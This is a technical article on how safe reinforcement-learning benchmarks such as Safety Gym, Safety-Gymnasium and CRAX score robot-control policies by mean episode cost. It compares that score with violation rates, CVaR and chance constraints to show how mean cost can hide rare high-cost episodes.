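# Mean episode cost and tail statistics in safe reinforcement-learning benchmarks

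## What safe reinforcement-learning benchmarks measure

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to do a task well while keeping a measure of undesirable behaviour, called cost, within a limit. Researchers compare algorithms on suites of simulated robot tasks, chiefly Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University published in 2023. Studies on these suites usually score safety by an agent's average cost per episode. That average can be under the limit even when a few episodes have very high costs, and whether researchers notice those episodes depends on which other statistics they compute.

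### Reward, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error, here by controlling a simulated robot. At each time step it receives observations, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current work it is a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. It starts when the simulator places the robot and lasts until time runs out or the simulator ends the attempt, after which everything resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the average return.

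Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, argue against pursuing safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something harmful. A designer can't know before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also note that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing harmful behaviour further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit can express this point directly, but there is no standard way to express it with a penalty.

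In safe reinforcement-learning benchmarks, the reward describes the task, and a separate signal called the cost records unsafe behaviour. The designer chooses how much cost to tolerate. The Safety-Gymnasium interface, for example, returns reward and cost as separate numbers at every step.

The mathematical form of this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on cost. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t of an episode that lasts T steps. The return is then R = r_0 + … + r_(T−1), and the episode cost is C = c_0 + … + c_(T−1). The problem is to find the policy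 that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the expectation, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and d is the budget. *SteinGate* (2026), a recent proposal for a tail-sensitive training method, still describes this as the typical formulation. The framework has room for other limits, for instance on the probability that the total cost passes some level, and for several costs with a budget each. Ray and colleagues folded all their safety requirements into one cost and limited its expectation, and that became the usual practice.

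The budget applies to the episode total, averaged over episodes, so no single step or episode can break it. Most training methods discount later steps, giving them less weight than earlier ones, but benchmarks score undiscounted totals. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that the implementations they tested learn from discounted targets, while their evaluation uses the plain totals R and C.

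### Safety Gym

Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and gives a robot a task in a cluttered space. Point, the simplest of its three robots, moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

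Each robot can attempt any of three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a marked circle. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several. In Push, it pushes a box into a circle. After each success, the simulator picks a new target and leaves everything else where it was, so the robot can complete the task several times in one episode.

The things to avoid come in five kinds:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. They offer no physical resistance, so it can drive straight through one or sit in it.
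- Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should neither touch nor move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles that do not move.
- Buttons count as unsafe when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects, and the robot has to keep out of their way.

By default, the cost is 1 at a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues counted each unsafe step once, regardless of what made it unsafe, so the cost of an episode in their experiments is its number of unsafe steps. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, and their cost budget of 25 allows an average of one unsafe step in 40.

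Environment names combine robot, task and level. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task with a moderate number of hazards. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which have costs.

Safety Gym randomises the layout at the start of every episode to rule out policies that merely memorise one safe route. Ray and colleagues drew the layouts from continuous distributions, so the supply of new ones is practically endless. They evaluated the finished policy by its average return and average cost, and the training run also by the total cost accumulated during it.

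### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a software library that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on MuJoCo itself, keeping the original robots and tasks and adding more robots, tasks with camera input, multi-agent tasks, and a library of 16 algorithms. Most of the evidence about cost tails comes from the navigation tasks inherited from Safety Gym and the newer velocity-limited locomotion tasks.

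Navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium work much as they did in Ray and colleagues' experiments, but costs are counted slightly differently. In the code on its *Task Example* page, Goal1 has eight hazards and one vase that carries no cost, and Goal2 has more of both. Tetteh and Fleming describe the navigation cost at each step as the sum of the 0/1 signals enabled for the task, so a robot that stands in a hazard while touching a gremlin can incur a cost of 2 in one step.

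In the locomotion tasks, which have no obstacles, a simulated body such as HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane) or Ant (a four-legged walker) earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which its speed exceeds a threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the threshold is half the top speed that an agent reaches after a million steps of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that ignores cost. The developers have revised these thresholds between versions, raising Hopper's, for example, from 0.373 to 0.740, so cost figures from the two versions are for different tasks.

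Episodes again last up to 1,000 steps, and studies usually keep d = 25. The table lists nine environments that recur in the literature on cost tails. For each, it gives the average return and cost that Ji and colleagues measured for PPO without a cost limit, over ten evaluation rounds and several random seeds. Speeds are in the simulator's units.

| Environment | What incurs cost | PPO return | PPO mean cost |
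|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Hazards | 26.3 | 48 |
| PointGoal2 | More hazards, and vases | 26.4 | 159 |
| PointButton1 | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | 26.1 | 151 |
| CarButton1 | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | 15.7 | 399 |
| PointPush1 | Hazards | 0.8 | 58 |
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 3.21 | 7,014 | 933 |
| Hopper | Speed above 0.74 | 2,378 | 543 |
| Ant | Speed above 2.62 | 5,900 | 944 |
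| Walker2d | Speed above 2.34 | 6,312 | 900 |

On PointGoal1, an agent that ignores cost incurs about twice the budgeted cost. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it exceeds the speed limit on more than 90% of steps. Returns differ in scale by a factor of several hundred between the two families of tasks, so they can be compared only within a task.

### The algorithms

Three of the standard algorithms share one device, the Lagrangian penalty. Instead of the constrained problem they work on the single objective

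E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and adjust the multiplier λ, which can never be negative, as training proceeds. While average cost is above the budget λ rises and cost weighs more heavily in the policy's objective; once cost falls below the budget λ shrinks again. Tetteh and Fleming draw attention to what drives this adjustment: only the gap between average cost and budget enters it, so two policies with the same average get the same correction however differently their costs spread over episodes. Nor does the device guarantee that a neural-network policy will meet even the average limit.

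PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add this penalty to PPO and trust region policy optimisation, two algorithms that limit how far each update moves the policy. SAC-Lagrangian adds it to soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past steps and favours some randomness in its actions. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) recomputes its penalty at every update by solving a small constrained problem, whereas the Lagrangian methods adjust theirs gradually. First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS) finds the best constrained update while ignoring the form of the network, then moves the network towards it.

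All five target average cost. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) instead estimates how accumulated cost is distributed and penalises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst tail of that distribution.

### Episodes and training runs

A trained policy is fixed, but its cost still varies between episodes. In navigation tasks, much of this variation comes from the layout. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the Goal task draws the positions of the robot and objects uniformly from a square, and their orientations uniformly from the full circle. The robot may therefore have open floor between it and the goal in one episode and a cluster of hazards there in another. During the episode, new targets appear at random and obstacles called gremlins move around.

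Policies can also add randomness, because many sample each action from a probability distribution. Tetteh and Fleming removed this randomness by always taking the mean action. Costs still varied a great deal because each reset produced a new layout.

Other suites also vary the physics. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a robot-control benchmark that can randomise a robot's mass and dimensions, disturb its actions and sensor readings, or apply outside forces that mimic wind. In their comparison of suites, Yuan, Hall and colleagues list the initial state as Safety Gym's only uncertain condition and moving adversaries as its only disturbance. An episode-cost distribution from Safety Gym therefore describes how a policy copes with different layouts under the same physics, not how it would cope with a heavier robot or a faulty sensor.

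The task families also differ in how random they are. Ji and colleagues report that the algorithms' results were similar on the velocity tasks, where all average costs were within the limit, but differed widely on the navigation tasks.

A second kind of variation comes from training. Each training run produces one policy and uses one random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights and the actions it tries early on. The same algorithm with the same settings produces a different policy if the seed changes. Yuan and colleagues mention random seeds and the choice of settings as reasons why reinforcement-learning results are often hard to reproduce.

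Returns can differ greatly between runs. Tetteh and Fleming report an average return of 3,255 across three runs of SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 2,757. On Ant, the same algorithm averaged 2,909 with a standard deviation of only 40.

More evaluation episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, because episodes from one trained policy provide no information about the policy that another seed would have produced. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each policy for 100 episodes and, for most results, train three policies per algorithm and task, so a typical entry in their tables is based on 300 episodes but only three policies.

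## Mean episode cost as a safety score

Judging a policy's safety by its mean cost, the average of C, goes back to the Safety Gym paper, in which Ray and colleagues also proposed rules for ranking agents by mean cost. Until then, researchers had no agreed way to compare methods. Some looked at plots of average cost during training and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an undesired state.

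### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues track three numbers throughout training:

- The average return, which the agent should maximise.
- The average episode cost, which it should keep within the budget d.
- The cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began, divided by the number of steps so far.

Mean episode return and mean episode cost describe the current policy, while the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, including the agent's earlier mistakes. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 per episode, a training run that meets the budget exactly on average has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025.

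They then compare agents by two rules. Any agent that fails the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of return. Between two agents that satisfy it after equally long training, one dominates if it does better on return or cost rate and at least as well on the other. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates. The final policy's mean cost is therefore used only to decide whether an agent satisfies the constraint. Policies with mean costs of 5 and 24 both satisfy it, and the rules don't otherwise use the difference.

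To compare algorithms across environments, Ray and colleagues express each result relative to that of PPO, which ignores cost. For return and cost rate they simply divide by PPO's figure. For the constraint they compute a normalised violation,

M = max(0, J − d) / max(ε, J_PPO − d)

where J is the run's average episode cost, J_PPO is PPO's average episode cost in the same environment, and ε is a tiny number (10⁻⁶) that prevents division by zero. If PPO averages 75 and another algorithm averages 35, then M = 10/50 = 0.2. Any average within the budget gives zero, so a very cautious training run cannot make up for one that exceeds the budget. Within a run there is no such protection, because the formula takes the average first, and cheap episodes have by then offset expensive ones.

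The table shows their results at the end of training, as averages over all 18 environments with costs and three training runs in each.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

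CPO has more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, but it ranks below both because its excess over the budget is 59% of PPO's. The two Lagrangian methods pass only because Ray and colleagues accept a violation "within noise of zero", a tolerance they do not quantify. Neither dominates the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. In the six environments with the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian has a normalised return of 0.0 and still ranks above CPO, which has a return of 0.552 but a violation of 1.065. Ray and colleagues tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn against treating the results as each algorithm's best possible performance.

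They expected their choice of the cost rate to be controversial. An obvious alternative is to count only the cost above the budget. They prefer to count all of it because "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". A lower cost rate also directly means that fewer unsafe things happened, and the rate can be compared between training runs of somewhat different lengths.

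Ray and colleagues concede that cost rate does not distinguish a training run whose average episode cost stays at 25 from one whose average swings between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, although the unstable run is, in their view, clearly less desirable. The same objection applies to a finished policy's mean episode cost, because the costs of individual episodes can also swing between 0 and 50.

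Later work has measured the swings during training. Ji and colleagues sorted algorithms' training costs into bands and found that PPO-Lagrangian landed more often than CPO in both the "Strongly Safe" and the "Strongly Unsafe" band. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in the benchmark *CRAX*, average the excess over the budget across training and divide it by the budget. On this measure the steady run above scores 0 and the swinging run 0.5. Unlike the cost rate, however, the measure does not distinguish a run that always costs 25 from one that never costs anything. It is also calculated from costs averaged over evaluation episodes, so it does not show whether a single policy's costs vary between episodes.

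### What later suites report

The mean became standard, but the cost rate did not. Gronauer (2022) introduced *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a suite of 16 robot tasks, and kept the ranking by return among agents that satisfy the constraint. He deliberately ignored violations during training because he had in mind policies trained in simulation and then moved to a real robot, where only the finished policy can do damage. His table lists mean cost divided by the task's limit, which is 25, 10 or 0.2, so a ratio of 0.9 can mean a cost of 22.5 on one task and 0.18 on another.

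Gronauer's results also show how much meeting the cost limit depends on the training and evaluation procedure. In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, whereas Gronauer found it within the limit on 13 of 16 tasks, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian. He attributes this to gradually reducing the random noise in CPO's actions during training, and he switched the noise off for evaluation. He also tried several settings for each algorithm and task and published the one with the highest return among those that met the limit. This selection favours settings whose measured mean cost was low by chance, so new runs would probably have a somewhat higher mean cost.

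Ji and colleagues report average returns and costs without any measure of spread. Their table shows mean costs above the limit of 25 in grey, those within it in black, and the highest return among the algorithms that comply in green. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost of 25.23 on HalfCheetah counts as a breach. This contradicts their statement that all average costs on the velocity tasks were within the limit, as do larger breaches in the table, up to 59.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid.

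OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a library by many of the same developers, adds a ± figure to each mean. The caption to a table of ordinary algorithms defines this figure as the standard deviation from ten evaluation rounds over several training runs, but the caption to the table of safe algorithms does not define it. If it means the same thing there, it combines differences between training runs with differences between evaluations of the same policy.

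The OmniSafe table lists a cost of 59.56 ± 117.37 for TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid. The mean almost matches Ji and colleagues' figure, but the spread is about twice the mean. Costs cannot be negative, so a few very high values must account for much of the spread. Both numbers would fit, for example, if four cases in five had a cost of about 1 and the fifth had a cost of about 294. The developers' script uses five random seeds, so the fifth case could be a single failed training run. It could equally be one bad episode in five from every policy, which would need a different remedy.

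Small differences in mean cost also determine whether an algorithm passes. For PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, Ji and colleagues measured a mean of 37.62 with their own implementation and about 19 with the Safety Gym implementation. The OmniSafe figure is 25.80 ± 34.99. The same algorithm on the same task thus passes, narrowly fails or clearly fails, depending on the implementation.

CRAX has the most thorough evaluation of the group. Tomilin and colleagues train ten policies for each algorithm and task and average cost over 128 evaluation episodes. Their error bars are 95% confidence intervals across training runs, which show how precisely the experiment estimates an algorithm's mean cost. More training runs narrow these intervals even if cost varies as much between episodes as before, so a short error bar is not evidence that episodes have similar costs.

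The summary table lists two figures per algorithm. "Wins" is the number of environments in which the algorithm earned the highest reward among those with a mean cost below 25, and "Safe%" is the percentage of environments in which its mean cost was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian has a Safe% of 96 because its mean cost was below 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Safe% does not measure the share of episodes that were safe. P3O, which raises its penalty as violations persist, has the most wins, with 8, but a Safe% of only 71.

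Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint more strictly than they test it. The definition requires expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state, but the evaluation averages cost over the starting states sampled. A policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit from only a few starting states can therefore violate the constraint and still pass the test. They list using only expected cumulative cost as one of their limitations.

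| Suite | Cost statistic in the tables | Evaluation | Training runs | Measure of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Normalised violation and cost rate | Measurements during training | 3 | None |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Mean cost divided by limit | Final policy without action noise | 4 | None |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Mean cost, also divided by limit | 10 rounds | Several | None |
| OmniSafe | Mean cost | 10 rounds | Several | ±, with a definition only for the ordinary algorithms |
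| CRAX | Mean cost, wins and Safe% | 128 episodes | 10 | 95% confidence interval across runs |

### The case for the mean

Mean cost is useful because it gives the expected total over many episodes. A policy with a mean cost of 20 has an expected total of 200,000 units over 10,000 episodes, however unevenly they fall. Neither a quantile nor a violation rate gives this total. The total is what matters to the operator if each unit is a small, separate harm, such as a little wear on a joint or a moment of wasted energy. The velocity tasks come close to this case, because an agent that drifts slightly over the speed limit incurs many identical small costs.

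The mean can also be estimated well from limited data. Its standard error, the typical error in the estimate, is the standard deviation of episode cost divided by the square root of the number of episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 35, the standard error with 128 episodes is about 3. Every episode contributes to that estimate, whereas an estimate of CVaR_0.1 averages only the worst 13 or so. The advantage shrinks when rare episodes account for most of the cost. If one episode in 40 costs 1,000 and the others cost nothing, a sample of ten will include no costly episodes 78% of the time, giving an estimated mean of zero instead of 25.

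Most of these algorithms are designed to control mean episode cost, so the mean shows whether they worked as intended. A high CVaR would show that the policy is unsuitable for some uses, but not that the algorithm failed to control the mean.

### When equal totals mean unequal harm

Ray and colleagues gave the equal-risk premise, qualified with "typically", as a reason to count all costs during training. Ranking finished policies by mean cost requires a similar premise, that the harm from an episode is proportional to its cost. Under that premise, expected harm is proportional to mean cost, so two policies with the same mean cost are equally safe.

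Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while an uneven one has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both have a mean cost of 25. The table gives their average harm per episode under four assumptions about how harm depends on C.

| Harm from one episode | Steady policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to cost: C | 25 | 25 |
| Accelerating: C² | 625 | 6,250 |
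| Only past a threshold: 1 if C > 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Complete at first contact: 1 if C > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Harm accelerates when each additional unit of cost does more damage than the last. A motor may survive many short overloads but burn out in one long one, which is closer to the threshold case. In both of these rows, the uneven policy is more dangerous, but the mean does not show this.

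In the last row, the uneven policy is the safer one. The harm is a broken vase, and the first contact does all the damage, so the steady policy breaks a vase in every episode and the uneven policy in only one out of ten. A tail statistic would mislead even more than the mean here, because it would rate the uneven policy as much worse. Whether the mean understates the danger of uneven costs therefore depends on what a unit of cost stands for, which the simulated tasks don't specify.

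### What a mean budget permits

If the mean episode cost stays within the budget, Markov's inequality gives the exact limit on how often episodes can reach or exceed a given higher cost. It requires only that episode cost is never negative.

Choose any cost level a greater than zero. Let I equal 1 in episodes that cost at least a, and 0 in all others. Then a × I can never exceed C: in the expensive episodes it equals a, which is at most C, and in the others it equals zero. The same must hold for the averages, and the average of I is the probability of an expensive episode. Hence

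a × P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] ≤ d, and so P(C ≥ a) ≤ d/a.

With d = 25, the budget permits the following:

| Episode cost of at least | Largest possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

A policy can reach each of these limits, but only one at a time, by incurring a cost of exactly a in a fraction d/a of episodes and no cost in the rest. Its mean cost then equals the budget, d. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the highest possible cost for an episode is 1,000, which occurs when the robot does something unsafe at every step. A policy that did this in one episode out of 40 and incurred no cost in the others would have a mean cost of 25 and a normalised violation of zero, so it would rank above a policy with a cost of 26 in every episode.

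Markov's inequality limits the share of episodes with a cost of 250 or more to the mean divided by 250, so a mean of 10 allows at most 4%. Knowing the standard deviation of episode cost tightens the limit much more. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by t or more is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). The OmniSafe table lists PointGoal1 costs of 22.98 ± 8.45 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 25.80 ± 34.99 for PPO-Lagrangian. If the ± figures describe single episodes, Cantelli's inequality lowers the limit from 9.2% to 0.14% for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 10.3% to 2.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. These tighter limits do not follow if the ± figures describe averages over several episodes or training runs.

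All these figures are upper limits, and a policy may stay far below them. Finding out how real policies' costs vary between episodes requires the cost of each episode. Tetteh and Fleming recorded these costs and used them to recompute the rankings under CVaR.

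## Violation rates

Once researchers have recorded the cost of each episode, the simplest summary is the share of episodes that exceed some limit. This is the violation rate,

V(k) = P(C > k),

where k is a threshold on episode cost. To estimate it, researchers run N episodes, count those that cost more than k, and divide by N. They have to choose k, and also which episodes to count. Papers differ on both choices and often publish the result simply as "violation rate".

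### One name for several quantities

Suppose a policy runs for 100 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps each, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost. Sixty episodes have a cost of 0, thirty have a cost of 10, eight have a cost of 50 and two have a cost of 400. The mean cost is 15, which is within a budget of 25. Researchers could report any of the four figures in the table as this policy's violation rate.

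| Count | Threshold | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any cost at all | C > 0 | 40% |
| Episodes over budget | C > 25 | 10% |
| Episodes over ten times the budget | C > 250 | 2% |
| Unsafe steps, out of all steps | None | 1.5% |

The last row is just the mean cost in other units, 15 unsafe steps out of 1,000.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, use the definition in the first row. They train teams of agents to do a task without collisions, then run the trained policies for 100 held-out episodes. An episode counts as a violation if it incurs a positive penalty at any step. In their version of HalfCheetah, the penalty applies whenever the robot is within 9 units of a wall, so an episode with a single step at 8.9 units counts the same as one spent entirely against the wall.

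The fraction of episodes that contain an unsafe step depends on how long episodes last. If each step were unsafe with probability 0.001, independently of the others, about 10% of 100-step episodes would contain an unsafe step, but 63% of 1,000-step episodes would. Two such rates are comparable only if the episodes have similar lengths.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the right threshold whenever any cost means catastrophic failure. They accept a positive budget for wear or battery use, but see no meaningful "acceptable" number of collisions between a robot and the people near it. They also object that using a budget such as 25 confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. They formulate the problem as maximising return subject to P(C > 0) = 0, and apply this constraint only to the finished policy because they assume training takes place in simulation.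 Since costs are never negative, a policy satisfies the constraint exactly when its mean cost is zero. Judging a policy by its mean cost can therefore give a different result from judging it by its violation rate only if the designer tolerates some cost.

### Violations during training

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the violation rate as the share of all training episodes whose cost exceeds 25. Its method aims to stop cost from swinging above and below the budget as the policy changes. It adjusts the Lagrange multiplier by active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control-engineering technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

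Like Safety Gym's cost rate, this rate combines episodes from many successive policies. If a training run exceeds the budget in every one of its first 40% of episodes and in none after that, its violation rate is 40%, even though its final policy never exceeds the budget.

Zhang and colleagues tested final policies separately on Swimmer, one of the velocity tasks. In three of the four combinations of algorithm and multiplier, the final policy's violation rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the rate they define as covering training. For PPO with ADRC, the training rate was 6.95% and the final policy's rate was 14.16%.

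They also report a "violation magnitude", the average amount by which violating episodes exceed the budget. The table shows their results for three variants of PPO on CarCircle, where the robot drives around a circular track. The variant with a PID controller adjusts the multiplier according to the current gap between cost and budget, the gap's accumulated total and its rate of change. Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by the spread.

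| Multiplier | Violation rate in training (%) | Magnitude | Mean cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 46.74 ± 20.16 | 15.85 ± 17.40 | 33.54 ± 20.09 |
| PID | 52.78 ± 17.62 | 12.29 ± 8.14 | 31.24 ± 10.31 |
| ADRC | 21.35 ± 13.09 | 7.74 ± 6.46 | 18.85 ± 9.30 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method has a lower violation rate than PID, but a higher violation magnitude and mean cost. The violation rates differ by 6 points, while the spread is about 20 points, so the experiment does not establish which method exceeds the budget more often.

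At least some of the magnitudes do not match the definition. If a share p of episodes exceed the budget d by m on average, the mean cost can be at most d + p × m, because the other episodes cost no more than d. For TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored steps, with the ordinary multiplier on RacecarGoal, p is 0.753 and the magnitude is 19.93. That limits the mean cost to 40.0, but Zhang and colleagues report 42.57. The magnitude would fit if it were an average over all episodes, with compliant ones counted as zero. But their entry for PPO with the ordinary multiplier on AntPush cannot be such an average, because the magnitude of 3.65 is larger than the mean cost of 0.61. Either the tables mix two definitions or one of the entries is wrong.

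Tomilin and colleagues use "cumulative violation" to mean overshoot during training, not a share of episodes. Its value for P3O on a humanoid velocity task is above 1, which would be impossible for a share.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the violation rate instead of the mean cost:

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where δ is the probability of violation that the designer will accept. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the equivalent form, that cost must stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ, but applies it to discounted cost. It allows several costs, each with its own d and δ. The policy may use information about the episode so far as well as the current state, because the constraint applies to the whole trajectory. A robot that has already used 24 of its 25 units may need to behave differently from one in the same place that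 has used none.

A policy can satisfy the mean constraint and violate the chance constraint, or the reverse. The uneven policy described earlier costs 250 in one episode out of ten. With d = 25 and δ = 0.05, it just meets the mean budget, but its violation rate of 10% is twice what the chance constraint allows. A policy that costs 1,000 in 4% of episodes and nothing in the rest satisfies the chance constraint, but its mean cost of 40 exceeds the budget.

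By Markov's inequality, keeping the mean episode cost at or below δ × d guarantees the chance constraint. For d = 25 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 1.25, one-twentieth of the usual budget.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar argument to limit the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. For an episode with T + 1 states, the method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one. Without discounting, these add up to U − δ, where U is the number of unsafe states. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero therefore means

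E[U] ≤ δ.

If the mean number of unsafe states per episode is at most δ, then by the same inequality, at most a fraction δ of episodes contain an unsafe state. An ordinary algorithm for mean constraints can therefore enforce a probability limit, but the mean constraint is stricter than necessary when unsafe states come in long stretches. If every unsafe episode contained 20 unsafe states, a δ of 0.05 would allow only one unsafe episode in 400.

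The probability in a safety guarantee is not always a proportion of episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, constrains expected cost in an environment whose true dynamics the agent does not know. A guarantee that such a constraint holds with 95% probability would express confidence that the mean cost is within budget, not that 95% of episodes are.

### Frequency without severity

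The main advantage of a violation rate is that it is easy to interpret. A policy with a rate of 6% will exceed the threshold in about 600 of the next 10,000 episodes if conditions stay the same. Each episode either exceeds the threshold or does not, so standard confidence intervals for proportions apply. A single extreme episode also has little influence on the estimate. Among 100 episodes, one with a cost of 1,000 adds 10 to the mean but only one percentage point to the violation rate.

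The violation rate does not measure how far an episode exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 25, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. Once an episode has passed the threshold, the rest of it cannot change the count, so a method that trained a policy only to meet a chance constraint would not penalise any further cost in that episode.

A method that exceeds the budget less often can still have the same average excess cost if its violations are larger. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both the violation rate and the excess cost, which is the average over all episodes of max(0, C − d). The excess cost equals the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot of a violating episode. On Ant, A-Lag has a violation rate of 0.184, about half of Safe AD's 0.356. However, A-Lag's violating episodes exceed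 the budget by about 12 on average, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so both methods have an excess cost of about 2.2.

The contrast is sharper in an experiment by Tetteh and Fleming, who varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They used OQ-SAC, their version of soft actor-critic that penalizes predicted tail cost, and kept the training seed, penalty weight and budget of 25 fixed. They trained one policy for each number of hazards and ran it for 100 episodes. The table gives their results, with the share of episodes within budget converted into a violation rate. CVaR_0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

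| Hazards | Return | Violation rate (C > 25) | Return in episodes within budget | CVaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.1 / d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 28.0 | 40.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | −0.4 | 116.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 27.4 | 82.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 27.7 | 176.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 4.9 | 397.2 | 15.9 |

The two-hazard policy has a lower violation rate than the one-hazard policy, going over budget in 6% of episodes rather than 10%, but its CVaR_0.1 is almost three times as high.

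The one-hazard policy exceeds the budget of 25 in ten of its 100 episodes. These ten are its worst tenth, and their average cost of 40.9 is about 16 above the budget. The two-hazard policy exceeds the budget in only six episodes, so its worst ten include four that cost between 0 and 25 each. The ten cost 1,162 in total, so the six violations cost between 1,062 and 1,162 together, or an average of 177 to 194. Averaged over all 100 episodes, the excess cost is 1.6 for the one-hazard policy and between 9 and 10 for the two-hazard policy.

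The policies with four and sixteen hazards have almost the same violation rate, 38% and 37%, but the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes (CVaR_0.1) is nearly five times as high with sixteen. The eight-hazard policy exceeds the budget far more often than the sixteen-hazard policy, yet its CVaR_0.1 is less than half as high. Violation rate and CVaR_0.1 give opposite rankings for four of the ten pairs of policies in the table.

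The five policies come from one training seed and were each trained in a different environment, so the experiment cannot show how the number of hazards affects safety in general. The difference between six and ten violations in 100 episodes could easily be chance, and the two-hazard policy earns almost no return. The arithmetic still shows that a policy can have a low violation rate and violations with very high costs.

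Violation rates at higher thresholds recover some of the missing information. When costs are whole numbers, the mean cost is the sum of P(C > k) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because an episode with cost C exceeds C of these thresholds. In the example at the start of this section, the rate is 40% for the ten thresholds from 0 to 9, 10% for the forty from 10 to 49, and 2% for the 350 from 50 to 399. These ranges contribute 4, 4 and 7 to the mean of 15, so nearly half of it comes from thresholds that only 2% of episodes exceed.

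Tetteh and Fleming counted episodes above one cost threshold, 250, which is ten times the budget. They ran one SAC-Lagrangian policy for 200 episodes on HalfCheetah and another for 200 episodes on PointButton1. Costs exceeded the threshold in 85 episodes (42.5%) on HalfCheetah and 6 (3%) on PointButton1. The HalfCheetah costs form two separate clusters, one low and one high, while the PointButton1 costs are more spread out.

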